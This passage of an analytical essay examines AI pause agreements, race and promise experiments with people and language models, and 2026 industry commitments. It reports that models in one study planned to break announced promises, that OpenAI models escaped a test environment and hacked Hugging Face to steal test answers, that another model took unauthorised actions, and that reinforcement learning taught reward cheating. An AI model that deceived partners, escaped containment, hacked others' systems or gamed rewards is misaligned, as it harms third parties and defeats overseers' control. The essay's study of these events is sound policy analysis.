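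The other parties should also keep holding the leaver's deposit after it gives notice. If the leaver gets all of it back at that point, it has nothing to lose by starting restricted work early. If it could gain 1 by doing so, with an even chance of being detected, the others need to hold at least 2 until the exit is complete. They can return anything above that as the leaver completes each stage. For example, it might first regain the right to build data centres, then to fill them with chips, and only at the end to train new models. Rules built into the chips would have a similar effect. In Aarne and Petrie's ruleset-based agreement, a state that wanted to leave would have to manufacture new chips without the locks, which would give the others time to react.

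Exit stages also let the remaining parties obstruct a lawful exit by disputing whether the departing developer has completed each stage. A developer that expects this may never join, or may leave without notice and accept the loss of its deposit.

An agreement also needs a way to end once it has served its purpose. Finke examined arms control and environmental treaties and found that none stated the conditions under which the whole treaty would end. For AI, Finke proposes a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would draw up conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

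A fixed term may attract a party that can postpone its plans but can't give them up. But Finke notes that developers confident that the limits will lapse can spend the term preparing to speed up afterward. In Gan's example, even monitoring at half price supports an agreement for less than three years, so a five-year pause would need much cheaper monitoring, a limit on new chips or some other way to keep breakout slow.

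### Promises from the researchers

A proposal published in 2026 relies on commitments from individual researchers rather than from companies or governments. Each researcher would promise to stop working on more capable AI for a set number of months if enough colleagues at the leading American and Chinese developers made the same promise. A survey would first find out what conditions they would accept. A website would then show the number of pledges at each company, without naming the company, so that signatories could see how close they were to the threshold. Once they reached it, they could take leave, walk out, or keep working but only on safety.

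A walkout that begins once enough researchers have pledged to join is appealing because even a chief executive who has sworn never to pause needs staff. But its effect depends on which companies the pledges come from. Suppose five developers each employ 100 key researchers, and the walkout begins at 300 pledges. If all 300 work for the three most cautious developers, those three stop and the two most determined continue fully staffed. Requiring at least 60 pledges from each company would prevent this, but then the researchers at any one company could block the walkout, much as a single holdout can block an agreement whose minimum participation clause requires everyone.

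The personal risks may keep many researchers from taking part in a pledged walkout. They could lose their jobs, and foreigners on American work visas might have only 60 days to find another sponsor. Chinese researchers may also face government scrutiny. As AI systems take over more of the research, a walkout will slow a company less, so the pledge may become less useful as the danger grows.

### A mediator that keeps refusals secret

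A developer may be willing to pause but afraid to say so. If it admits that it could accept a six-month pause, its rivals can use that against it even if the talks fail. One suggestion is to use a language model running in sealed hardware as the go-between. After everyone had checked the code, each developer would send the model its real terms, encrypted. If the model found terms that satisfied them all, it would announce the minimum conditions for a deal. Otherwise it would report only that no deal was possible and delete what it had received.

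With several developers, nobody would know who had blocked the deal. With only two, a developer that accepted would know the other had refused, unless the mediator sometimes withholds a deal that both would accept, as Fanning's does. Suppose it withholds one in five such deals. If A accepted and had thought B equally likely to accept or refuse, hearing that there is no deal raises A's estimate of the chance that B refused from 50 to 83 per cent, rather than to 100. However, two willing developers would miss a deal a fifth of the time.

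A developer could also submit insincere terms to find out what its rivals would accept. Making every submission binding would discourage this, but few companies would let a language model commit them to a pause, especially a model that might be biased by its training or manipulated by a clever submission. The mediator also can't tell who will comply. A developer that plans to sign and cheat would submit terms as readily as an honest one, and it would lose nothing from a match unless it had to pay a deposit at the same time.

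## Experiments on races, promises and planned defection

Most of the arguments so far assume that players know their payoffs and choose accordingly. Researchers have begun to test this assumption by having people play small race games, and by having language models, which might one day bargain for companies, play both race and promise games.

### People in a race for small stakes

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* analyses data from 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and earned more. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The company in front at the end won 100 points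 (a tie split them), but it could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time under the 10 per cent cap and 56 per cent under each of the higher caps. The researchers had wrongly predicted that players would be safer at 90 per cent than at 60. A gambling task that measured willingness to take risks didn't predict players' choices.

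The payoffs in this game reward a little racing at any cap, so players under the two higher caps were not necessarily reckless, even though mutual safety yields a higher payoff once the risk of a setback passes about 13 per cent. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, a single unsafe round wins the whole prize. Even under the 90 per cent cap, that round carries only a 10 per cent risk of a setback, so it raises the expected payoff from 59 to about 99.

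The rival's last move mattered much more than the cap. A player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high when the rival had just chosen it as when the rival had just chosen safe development. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant without controls for first moves. After a player's own unsafe move, the effect largely disappeared or reversed. The researchers turned to these analyses only after finding nothing in their planned comparisons.

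To explain the results, they simulated a population with four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move but differ in whether they open with a safe or an unsafe round. Higher-earning strategies spread by imitation. When success strongly drives imitation, the always-unsafe strategy dominates under the 10 per cent cap, the copier that opens unsafely under the 60 per cent cap, and the copier that opens safely under the 90 per cent cap. However, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues calculated in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) that this version predicts unsafe play of about 99, 98 and 2 per cent, far from what people did. The simulation comes close to the human data only with much weaker imitation and more random switching. Copying the rival is therefore a plausible explanation of the data, but the simulation is not strong evidence for it.

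The prize was worth only £2, and nobody could earn a bonus of more than £5. A setback hurt only the winner, so the game is closer to a company gambling with its own money than to one endangering everybody else. The players also could not make agreements. These data are only modest evidence that a developer will speed up when it sees its rival do so, though that may well be true.

### Language models in the same race

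Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player race against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, unsafe development made up 17 per cent of GPT-5-nano's choices, 22 per cent of Claude Sonnet 5's, 33 per cent of Claude Opus 5's and 54 per cent of GPT-5.4-nano's. The three Gemini models chose it 73 to 83 per cent of the time, and people chose it 56 per cent of the time.

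GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average but chose its moves differently. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of what people did next, but it predicted very little of what GPT-5.4-nano did. Only Claude Sonnet 5 clearly resembled people in this respect. Claude Opus 5 raced almost every time when the cap was low and almost never when it was high. Pham and colleagues also sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, Claude Opus 5 used only two, and three covered 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's races.

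A model's policy can be narrow and still easy to change. Pham and colleagues told some models how much risk their company's chief executive liked to take. Changing the description from most cautious to boldest raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In people, measured appetite for risk had almost no relation to racing. A company could therefore make its AI negotiator strongly inclined to race with one sentence of instructions, and a rival that had studied the same model under other instructions could badly misjudge it.

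Adding companies had no consistent effect on racing. With three, four and five companies, GPT-5-nano raced 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. The payoffs and prompt length changed along with the number of companies, so even these small differences may not be due to competition. When it had no instructions about risk, GPT-5-nano raced more when it was last (33 per cent) than when it was leading or tied for the lead (20 per cent). GPT-5.4-nano raced at nearly the same rate in every position.

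The models may also have misunderstood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the main comparison. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time. Its rate of unsafe play ranged from zero to about a third, depending on the story used to present the same game. The stronger models may well do better, but their racing rates were measured with only one wording of one game.

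### Promises that agents planned to break

A negotiator normally can't see the other party's plan to break a promise. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models write their plans down. In each round, five AI agents first wrote privately what they meant to do and what they would say. They then announced their intended actions one after another, read all the announcements and chose what to do. Announcements were free and non-binding. An agent broke its promise if its final action differed from its announcement, and Shi and colleagues counted the breach as premeditated if the agent's private plan already differed from the announcement. They tested GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 in six games of ten rounds, running each set-up 20 times.

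When all five agents ran on the same model, they broke just under half of their announcements across the six games. They had planned about four in five of those breaches.

Those averages combine games in which the models behaved very differently. One game is a five-player prisoner's dilemma in which diners split a restaurant bill. Everyone gets 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one, while a lone diner who orders the expensive dish gets 6.80 and leaves the others with 1.80. GPT-5.2 broke 97 per cent of its announcements in this game and had planned nearly all of those breaches. In a game where everyone's reward depends on the group's lowest effort, it broke only 15 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 broke none. In another game, everyone suffers unless one agent volunteers to give up a small gain. Claude broke 62 per cent of its announcements there and GPT-5.2 broke 29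 per cent, but fewer than one in twenty of GPT-5.2's breaches were planned, and the rest were changes of mind.

Some agents also abandoned their plans to defect. In about one in ten cases where the private plan contradicted the announcement, the agent did what it had announced. These agents had decided to defect but were not pre-committed, because they could back out without penalty.

A broken announcement is not always harmful. Llama agents dining together usually announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. They broke 98 per cent of their announcements and still earned 2.99 each, almost the best they could do as a group. GPT-5.2 agents broke nearly as many by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one, and earned 2.

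Honesty didn't guarantee cooperation either. When a Claude agent played with four GPT-5.2 agents, both models at first promised to order the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one about nine times in ten. By the fourth round they were truthfully announcing the expensive dish. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale, but they kept ordering it and earning a payoff of 2. The equivalent in a safety agreement is a party that stops cheating secretly and openly refuses to comply, which makes it easier for rivals to plan around but doesn't slow the race.

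Llama was the model that others exploited. It acted as if their announcements were true, ordering the cheap dish when they promised to. A single Llama agent earned 0.82 a round among four GPT-5.2 agents, who earned 2.37 each, and 0.02 among four Claude agents, who earned 2.62. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted all ten. Letting Llama speak last, after hearing the others, lowered its earnings to 0.23 and −0.10, respectively. However, two Llama agents among three GPT-5.2 agents earned 2.85 more than the GPT-5.2 agents did.

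A private plan is text that a model writes on request, and it may not reveal what produced the action. The instructions also told agents to maximise their own outcome and asked them separately what they would do and what they would say, which makes a difference between the two more likely. The four-in-five figure is therefore not an estimate of the share of treaty violations that AI agents would plan in advance. The exploitation result is more useful to a negotiator, because it shows a party losing round after round by acting on promises it could not enforce.

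### Which arrangements made models cooperate

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four arrangements that give a promise more force. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, playing each model against the others. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in four games: a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and a game of undercutting a rival's price.

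Under repetition, a player faces the same partner again, with an 80 per cent chance of another round each time. Under reputation, partners change every round, but each player sees how its new partner behaved recently. Under mediation, a player may hand its decision to a mediator whose rules everyone knows. The mediator might cooperate if both players delegate and defect otherwise, which is a conditional commitment much like those made by the programs that read each other. Under contracts, players agree on payments that depend on what each does. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its victim gets 0. If the players sign a contract under which a lone defector pays its victim 2, defecting alone brings only 1, so each does better by cooperating.

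The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them. In the table, 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually abandon models that earn less.

| Arrangement | Average across the six models | After users switch to better-earning models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
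| Reputation, changing partners | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition, same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without any arrangement, the newer models nearly always defected, while GPT-4o, the oldest, still cooperated about half the time in most of the games. GPT-4o was also the worst at using the arrangements. Under mediation it often failed to delegate and scored 0.24, while Claude, GPT-5.2 and both versions of Gemini scored between 0.76 and 0.87. The stronger models' scores differed more under contracts. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, and Claude, which Tewolde and colleagues describe as sometimes overly nice, scored 0.56. All six models were dated by the end of 2026, and the contrast with GPT-4o suggests that newer ones could behave differently.

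Cooperation fell by nearly half when partners changed. The models often cited uncertainty about the other player, and they cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in its last round than with one that had no history at all. Giving them more detail, including how a partner's earlier partners had behaved, lowered the score further, to 0.23. The few frontier developers keep meeting the same rivals, so repeated play with the same partner is probably the better comparison for them. But repeated play supports cooperation because a player can punish defection in the next round, and a developer that gains a decisive lead by defecting may leave its rivals unable to punish it.

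The near-perfect scores in the last column are weak evidence about a party that will defect regardless. Cooperation rises in the simulation partly because models that play badly disappear from the population, but a developer bound to race remains even when its policy earns less. A holdout can also reject a contract or decline to delegate. Tewolde and colleagues point out that everyone defecting remains a stable outcome under all of these arrangements.

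### Models as advisers in a crisis

GT-HarmBench, a set of AI risk scenarios by Cobben and colleagues, uses stories to describe the payoffs. In one of its 1,535 scenarios, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or accelerate, while a rival state makes the same choice. A language model advises each side in turn, so it is in effect playing against a copy of itself. Fifteen models missed the outcome with the highest total payoff in 39 per cent of cases. A miss doesn't always mean the advice was harmful, since some scenarios are coordination problems in which two harmless choices fail to match.

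In the prisoner's dilemma scenarios, both copies showed restraint 47 per cent of the time on average. The rate was 98 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 2 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast, so the average is a poor guide to how a particular adviser behaves. The models reached the best total payoff more often in chicken (77 per cent of the time) than in stag hunts (57 per cent).

The way a scenario presented the payoffs made a large difference. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories lowered the share of best outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken by 10.6 percentage points on average. When given only the numbers, the models settled on mutual defection in about 91 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas. This effect of presentation probably explains much of why models defected almost every time in CoopEval, which gives them bare games, but gave more cooperative advice here. An official who asks a model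 about a pause and attaches a payoff table may get more aggressive advice than one who describes the situation in words.

Cobben and colleagues also tested six models on scenarios with added text describing arrangements such as a mediator, a contract or an exchange of messages. The mediator, which privately recommended an action to each side, raised the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points from 62 per cent. Some of that gain may have come only from models' tendency to follow recommendations. Contracts added just 3 points, although they had been the most effective arrangement in CoopEval. The contracts in GT-HarmBench fixed the parties' actions, whereas those in CoopEval changed their payoffs.

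In the game of chicken, mutual crashes rose from 6 per cent of cases to 38 per cent with contracts and 26 per cent with messages, because models that expected the other side to swerve often drove straight. A developer that promises to give way in a game of chicken gives its rival a reason to race, and if the promise isn't binding, both may end up racing.

These are one-off decisions, so neither side can retaliate or build a reputation. A minister might also ignore the advice. Pairs of different models did about 6 points worse than copies of the same model, which matters because rival governments are unlikely to consult the same model.

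### A rival that will race whatever happens

No participants in these five studies were told that another player was bound to defect. The bargaining experiments with robot opponents and the contribution game in which some players had nothing to gain came closer, but none of these were races. In the race experiment with human participants, a player that always races appears only in the simulation.

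That experiment's payoffs still show how to respond to such a player. Racing in every round produces a tie, worth 68 points before any setback. Playing safe in one round and racing in the rest leaves the responder just behind, with 16.6 points and no risk of a setback, because only winners can suffer one.

| Cap on setback risk | Always race too | Play safe once and finish just behind |
|---|---|---|
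| 10 per cent | 61.2 | 16.6 |
| 60 per cent | 27.2 | 16.6 |
| 90 per cent | 6.8 | 16.6 |

Matching the committed racer is better until the cap reaches about 76 per cent, above which letting the rival win is better. If a setback ruined both companies, as an AI catastrophe might, the better choice would depend on how much danger the second racer added, as it did in the earlier models. If each racer brought a separate risk, the threshold would again be about 76 per cent.

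The players in these studies also had the same information about the payoffs, while developers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and how much it would harm them. A more direct test would tell players that their rival might be a program that always races, give them different estimates of the danger, and let them offer payments or ask for a deposit before the first round. This experiment would be cheap to run with language models, but someone would have to repeat it with people playing for more than £2.

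## What AI companies offered, refused and signed in 2026

Unlike the players in the race experiments, who were strangers, the frontier developers that discussed a slowdown in 2026 had already seen one another make safety promises and change them.

### Earlier promises and what became of them

An early example is OpenAI's 2018 charter, in which OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. This is a promise to give way, as in the game of chicken, but OpenAI decides which rivals qualify and how close they are. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) points out that the clause has no measurable criteria, so outsiders could hardly tell if OpenAI broke it.

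Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, promised to pause training if the company's safety measures fell behind its models. Except in an extreme emergency, the promise applied whatever rivals did. In October 2024 Anthropic added another exception. If another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because it would then add little to the total risk. OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025. It may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it first confirms that the risk has changed, publicly acknowledges the adjustment and judges that severe harm won't become meaningfully more likely.

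Such clauses keep a developer from being the only careful one, but a single careless rival can trigger them. If each of four rivals independently has a 10 per cent chance of such a release in a given year, the chance of at least one is 34 per cent. The clauses also rest on the assumption that a second careless developer adds little danger, and models of the AI race give conflicting results on that point.

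In February 2026 Anthropic adopted the third version of its policy, which dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still commits to delaying development if it believes that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It must also publish regular risk reports and a set of safety goals.

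Anthropic's main reason was that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It added that tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company couldn't achieve some of the strongest security measures alone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping alone wouldn't have helped anyone. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told the magazine he saw the change as a sign that methods for assessing risk were falling behind the models. He also worried that, without clear thresholds, danger could rise gradually without setting off an alarm.

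Anthropic had a reasonable bargaining argument for giving up unconditional restraint, because such restraint rewards rivals for racing. But the condition it kept gives rivals little reason to slow down. Its promise of restraint holds only while it leads, so a rival that slows down helps keep the promise in force but stays behind. The change also showed that Anthropic could revoke its best-known safety promise and tolerate the consequences, which rivals have reason to remember when they weigh its later offers.

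### Anthropic's June offer and the staff statement

In June Anthropic made an offer that did depend on its rivals' restraint. In *When AI builds itself*, an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. That would require systems for checking that developers around the world had stopped and that nobody was using the slowdown to secretly get ahead. Anthropic said it would help build these systems. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* reproduces the central passage.

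The wording, "we expect that we would", falls short of a binding promise. The condition is also hard to meet. If four rivals count as being at or near the frontier, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of agreeing to a verified pause, the chance that all four agree is only 41 per cent. The chance that at least three agree is 82 per cent, but Anthropic has a reason to require all four. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes the company's warning that a slowdown that lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe.

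In July the companies' own staff put pressure on them. OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from AI company employees, appeared on 28 July with 1,224 signatures, by Zvi Mowshowitz's count in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters his company had helped shape its wording.

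The signatories asked only for government support in building the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, not for any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to pause later but didn't want a pause now. This work could provide the verification that Anthropic's June offer depended on, but it wouldn't give a reluctant rival any reason to accept the offer.

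### Pauses that no rival had to match

By early September two developers had already slowed down without a deal. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, and that Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. In one of the incidents behind Anthropic's pause, its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a security test by a British government institute. Both companies traced part of the problem to reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error in which a model can learn to cheat for its reward. OpenAI added monitoring that alerts its staff within 30 minutes and pauses the work automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time.

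Neither company made its pause depend on the other's. Such restraint gains a player nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, but these pauses were short enough that the companies lost little. Felstead notes METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, a developer that stopped all progress for two weeks would forgo an increase of about 8 per cent in task length, and one that stopped for six weeks would forgo about 27 per cent. The pauses covered only part of each company's work, so the true loss was probably smaller.

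The companies may also have paused out of self-interest. Both were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, and an AI agent that attacks other companies would look bad to investors. The pauses are therefore good evidence that a frontier developer can tolerate a brief pause, but weaker evidence that it would accept prolonged restraint to secure a deal. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing.

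### Amodei's plan and its supporters

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) set out a plan for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of misaligned agents like those in the Hugging Face incident could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two for safety research before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

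Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
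3. Democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators immediately, whatever its rivals did. Altman agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms, while Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also responded favourably. Altman's reply was more useful than general agreement because others could check whether OpenAI admitted the evaluators. None of these replies set a limit on the speed of development.

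In his November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and establish a broader rule for pacing the frontier. In a post reproduced in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), he also said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

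He also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. This is in tension with the June offer to pause temporarily if others verifiably did. Anthropic might say that a short, verified pause differs from the kind he rejected, but the November essay gives a rival considering the June offer reason to doubt that it still stands. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) objects that Anthropic drives others towards superintelligence while encouraging them to compete on safety, and that its safety standards are still much too low.

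### What the refusers objected to

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, held that each company should handle safety itself, but Meta's chief scientist had signed the July statement. The company was therefore divided, somewhat like the states in Powell's account whose rulers and citizens prefer different settlements.

Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, had opposed Amodei's approach well before the talks. At a conference in Paris in June 2025, he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and argued that safe development should happen in the open. Nvidia also sells chips to AI developers, who would need fewer of them in a slowdown.

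President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a hoax, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. He also saw the contest with China as having a winner, a loser and probably no second place, IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported. *China Daily* compared the proposed agreement to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The complaint has some basis, since Amodei wants developers in democracies to agree first and the United States to keep the export controls that limit China's access to chips.

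Smaller companies feared that the leaders would write rules to protect themselves. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, wrote in a blog post that the plan was another attempt by Silicon Valley incumbents to shape regulation (quoted in The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes the same charge and alleges that METR, which Amodei had suggested as an evaluator, has financial and family ties to Anthropic. It also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Rivals won't rely on an inspector they suspect of working for Anthropic, whether or not the allegation about METR is true.

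The smaller companies' fear makes sense even if the leaders are sincere. Suppose coming first in the race is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2, and a challenger has a 30 per cent chance of overtaking the leader. If the race continues, the challenger can expect 4.4 and the leader 7.6. A freeze that preserves the present order gives the challenger 2 and the leader 10. The leader gains 2.4 even if AI is perfectly safe, so its support for a freeze is weak evidence of how dangerous it thinks AI is. The challenger loses 2.4, and should accept only if it expects the race to harm it by at least that much or if it gets a side payment.

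Amodei proposed slowing the frontier, and a limit that applied only there would let challengers catch up. That would answer much of Gomez's objection, but it would also remove the 2.4 that the leader gains from a freeze, so leaders would have to want the limit for the sake of safety.

### Which refusals are fixed

None of the companies that refused has publicly adopted a commitment device comparable to the bet Schelling's house buyer makes. Some of their objections are much more open to change than others.

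Zuckerberg's position looks like a preference about terms. He signed the White House accord within weeks and called it a starting point for industry-wide standards, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. He is therefore not the most stubborn kind of party, one that would refuse any joint undertaking. But the accord let each company manage its own safety, so signing it required little of him and doesn't show what he would do if others offered a verified limit on everyone.

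Endorsing a slowdown would embarrass Trump somewhat, because he has called the danger a hoax. But his administration had already restrained developers over security. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, as Nolan reported in July. The White House has also taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, according to Amodei. Trump therefore seems to object mainly to anything that might make the United States lose its lead. If so, the offer most likely to persuade him was a slowdown that China had verifiably joined, but nobody was able to make that offer.

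Huang's objection may be harder to resolve. A developer that pauses gains safety when its rivals also hold back, but Nvidia would mostly lose orders. Developers could slow down without his agreement, however, so his refusal might matter little unless he persuaded the government to block a slowdown. The smaller companies are the easiest to satisfy, at least in principle, because exemptions below the frontier or access to safety tools would address much of their complaint.

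### The accord of 29 September

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, supporters and refusers both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Trump, Amodei, Huang, Musk, Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, all signed. Hindustan Times reports that Amazon's founder and the heads of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD came to the White House meeting but didn't sign.

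Under the accord, each company sets up four layers of control. It monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including the risk that they hack other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator each check that the controls work. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

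| | Amodei's September plan | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Outside scrutiny | Evaluators with employee-like access to training and models | An outside auditor or evaluator for each company's controls |
| Limit on the pace of development | Yes, agreed among developers in democracies | None |
| Developers covered | All frontier developers | Six companies that signed |
| Coordination with other countries | Sought, where compliance can be verified | None |
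| Legal force | Governments should require evaluators and support coordination | None |

The accord is closest to Zuckerberg's position. According to IANS, its signatories declare that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves and called the accord morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A company that stopped complying would lose some of its reputation, but it would not break any law or lose a deposit. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its terms into law.

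The accord is shallow by the measure that Downs and colleagues use, which is how far an agreement makes its members depart from what they would have done anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit outside evaluators. The accord may have changed more for the other four companies, but how much depends on the auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. An auditor can confirm that a company's controls work as intended even if they were designed to do very little.

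The auditors could still become useful for a later agreement, because a conditional commitment needs someone inside each company who can check whether the condition is met. But under the accord, they report to their own company's board, and rivals have no right to see their findings. A rival would need to see at least some of those findings to decide whether to keep restraining itself.

On 3 December the White House said that the six companies would form their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they have a common standard to apply. Outsiders can easily check whether the companies keep this voluntary promise by the dates set, although a company could meet the first deadline by hiring an undemanding auditor.

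### An exchange over capability limits

On 30 November OpenAI's Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Developers would raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate for the next level. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

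They suggested a yardstick from Pachocki called perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next in a text of N words the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/N).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. If the probability is one quarter, the perplexity is 4. (In practice models predict fragments of words, but the calculation is the same.) Lower perplexity means better prediction, so an agreement would bar developers from going below a set limit until they had shown their safeguards were ready.

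A limit on perplexity applies to the result of pretraining, so it doesn't loosen as methods improve, unlike the limits on computing in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. But perplexity measures only part of a model's capability.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of a model's capability, is easy to game, and that using it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. That would be particularly unfortunate, since both companies had blamed reinforcement learning for part of the trouble in the summer.

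A developer could secretly cheat on this measure by adding noise to its model during the test. Suppose the model gives every correct word a probability of one half, and the noise lowers that to 0.4. Measured perplexity rises from 2 to 2.5, so the model looks less capable. The developer can then remove the noise and use the model as before. To catch this, an inspector would have to test the system that the company actually runs, which is much harder than checking a published number.

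OpenAI and Anthropic seem to disagree more about how to measure a limit than about whether to have one. The choice of measure still matters for bargaining, because a developer ahead in pretraining would lose from different limits than one ahead in reinforcement learning. Anthropic's published figures gave both sides something concrete to argue over. The proposal had not become an agreement by early December, and it offers a reluctant developer such as Meta no new reason to join.

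### Why a binding pause resembles a cartel

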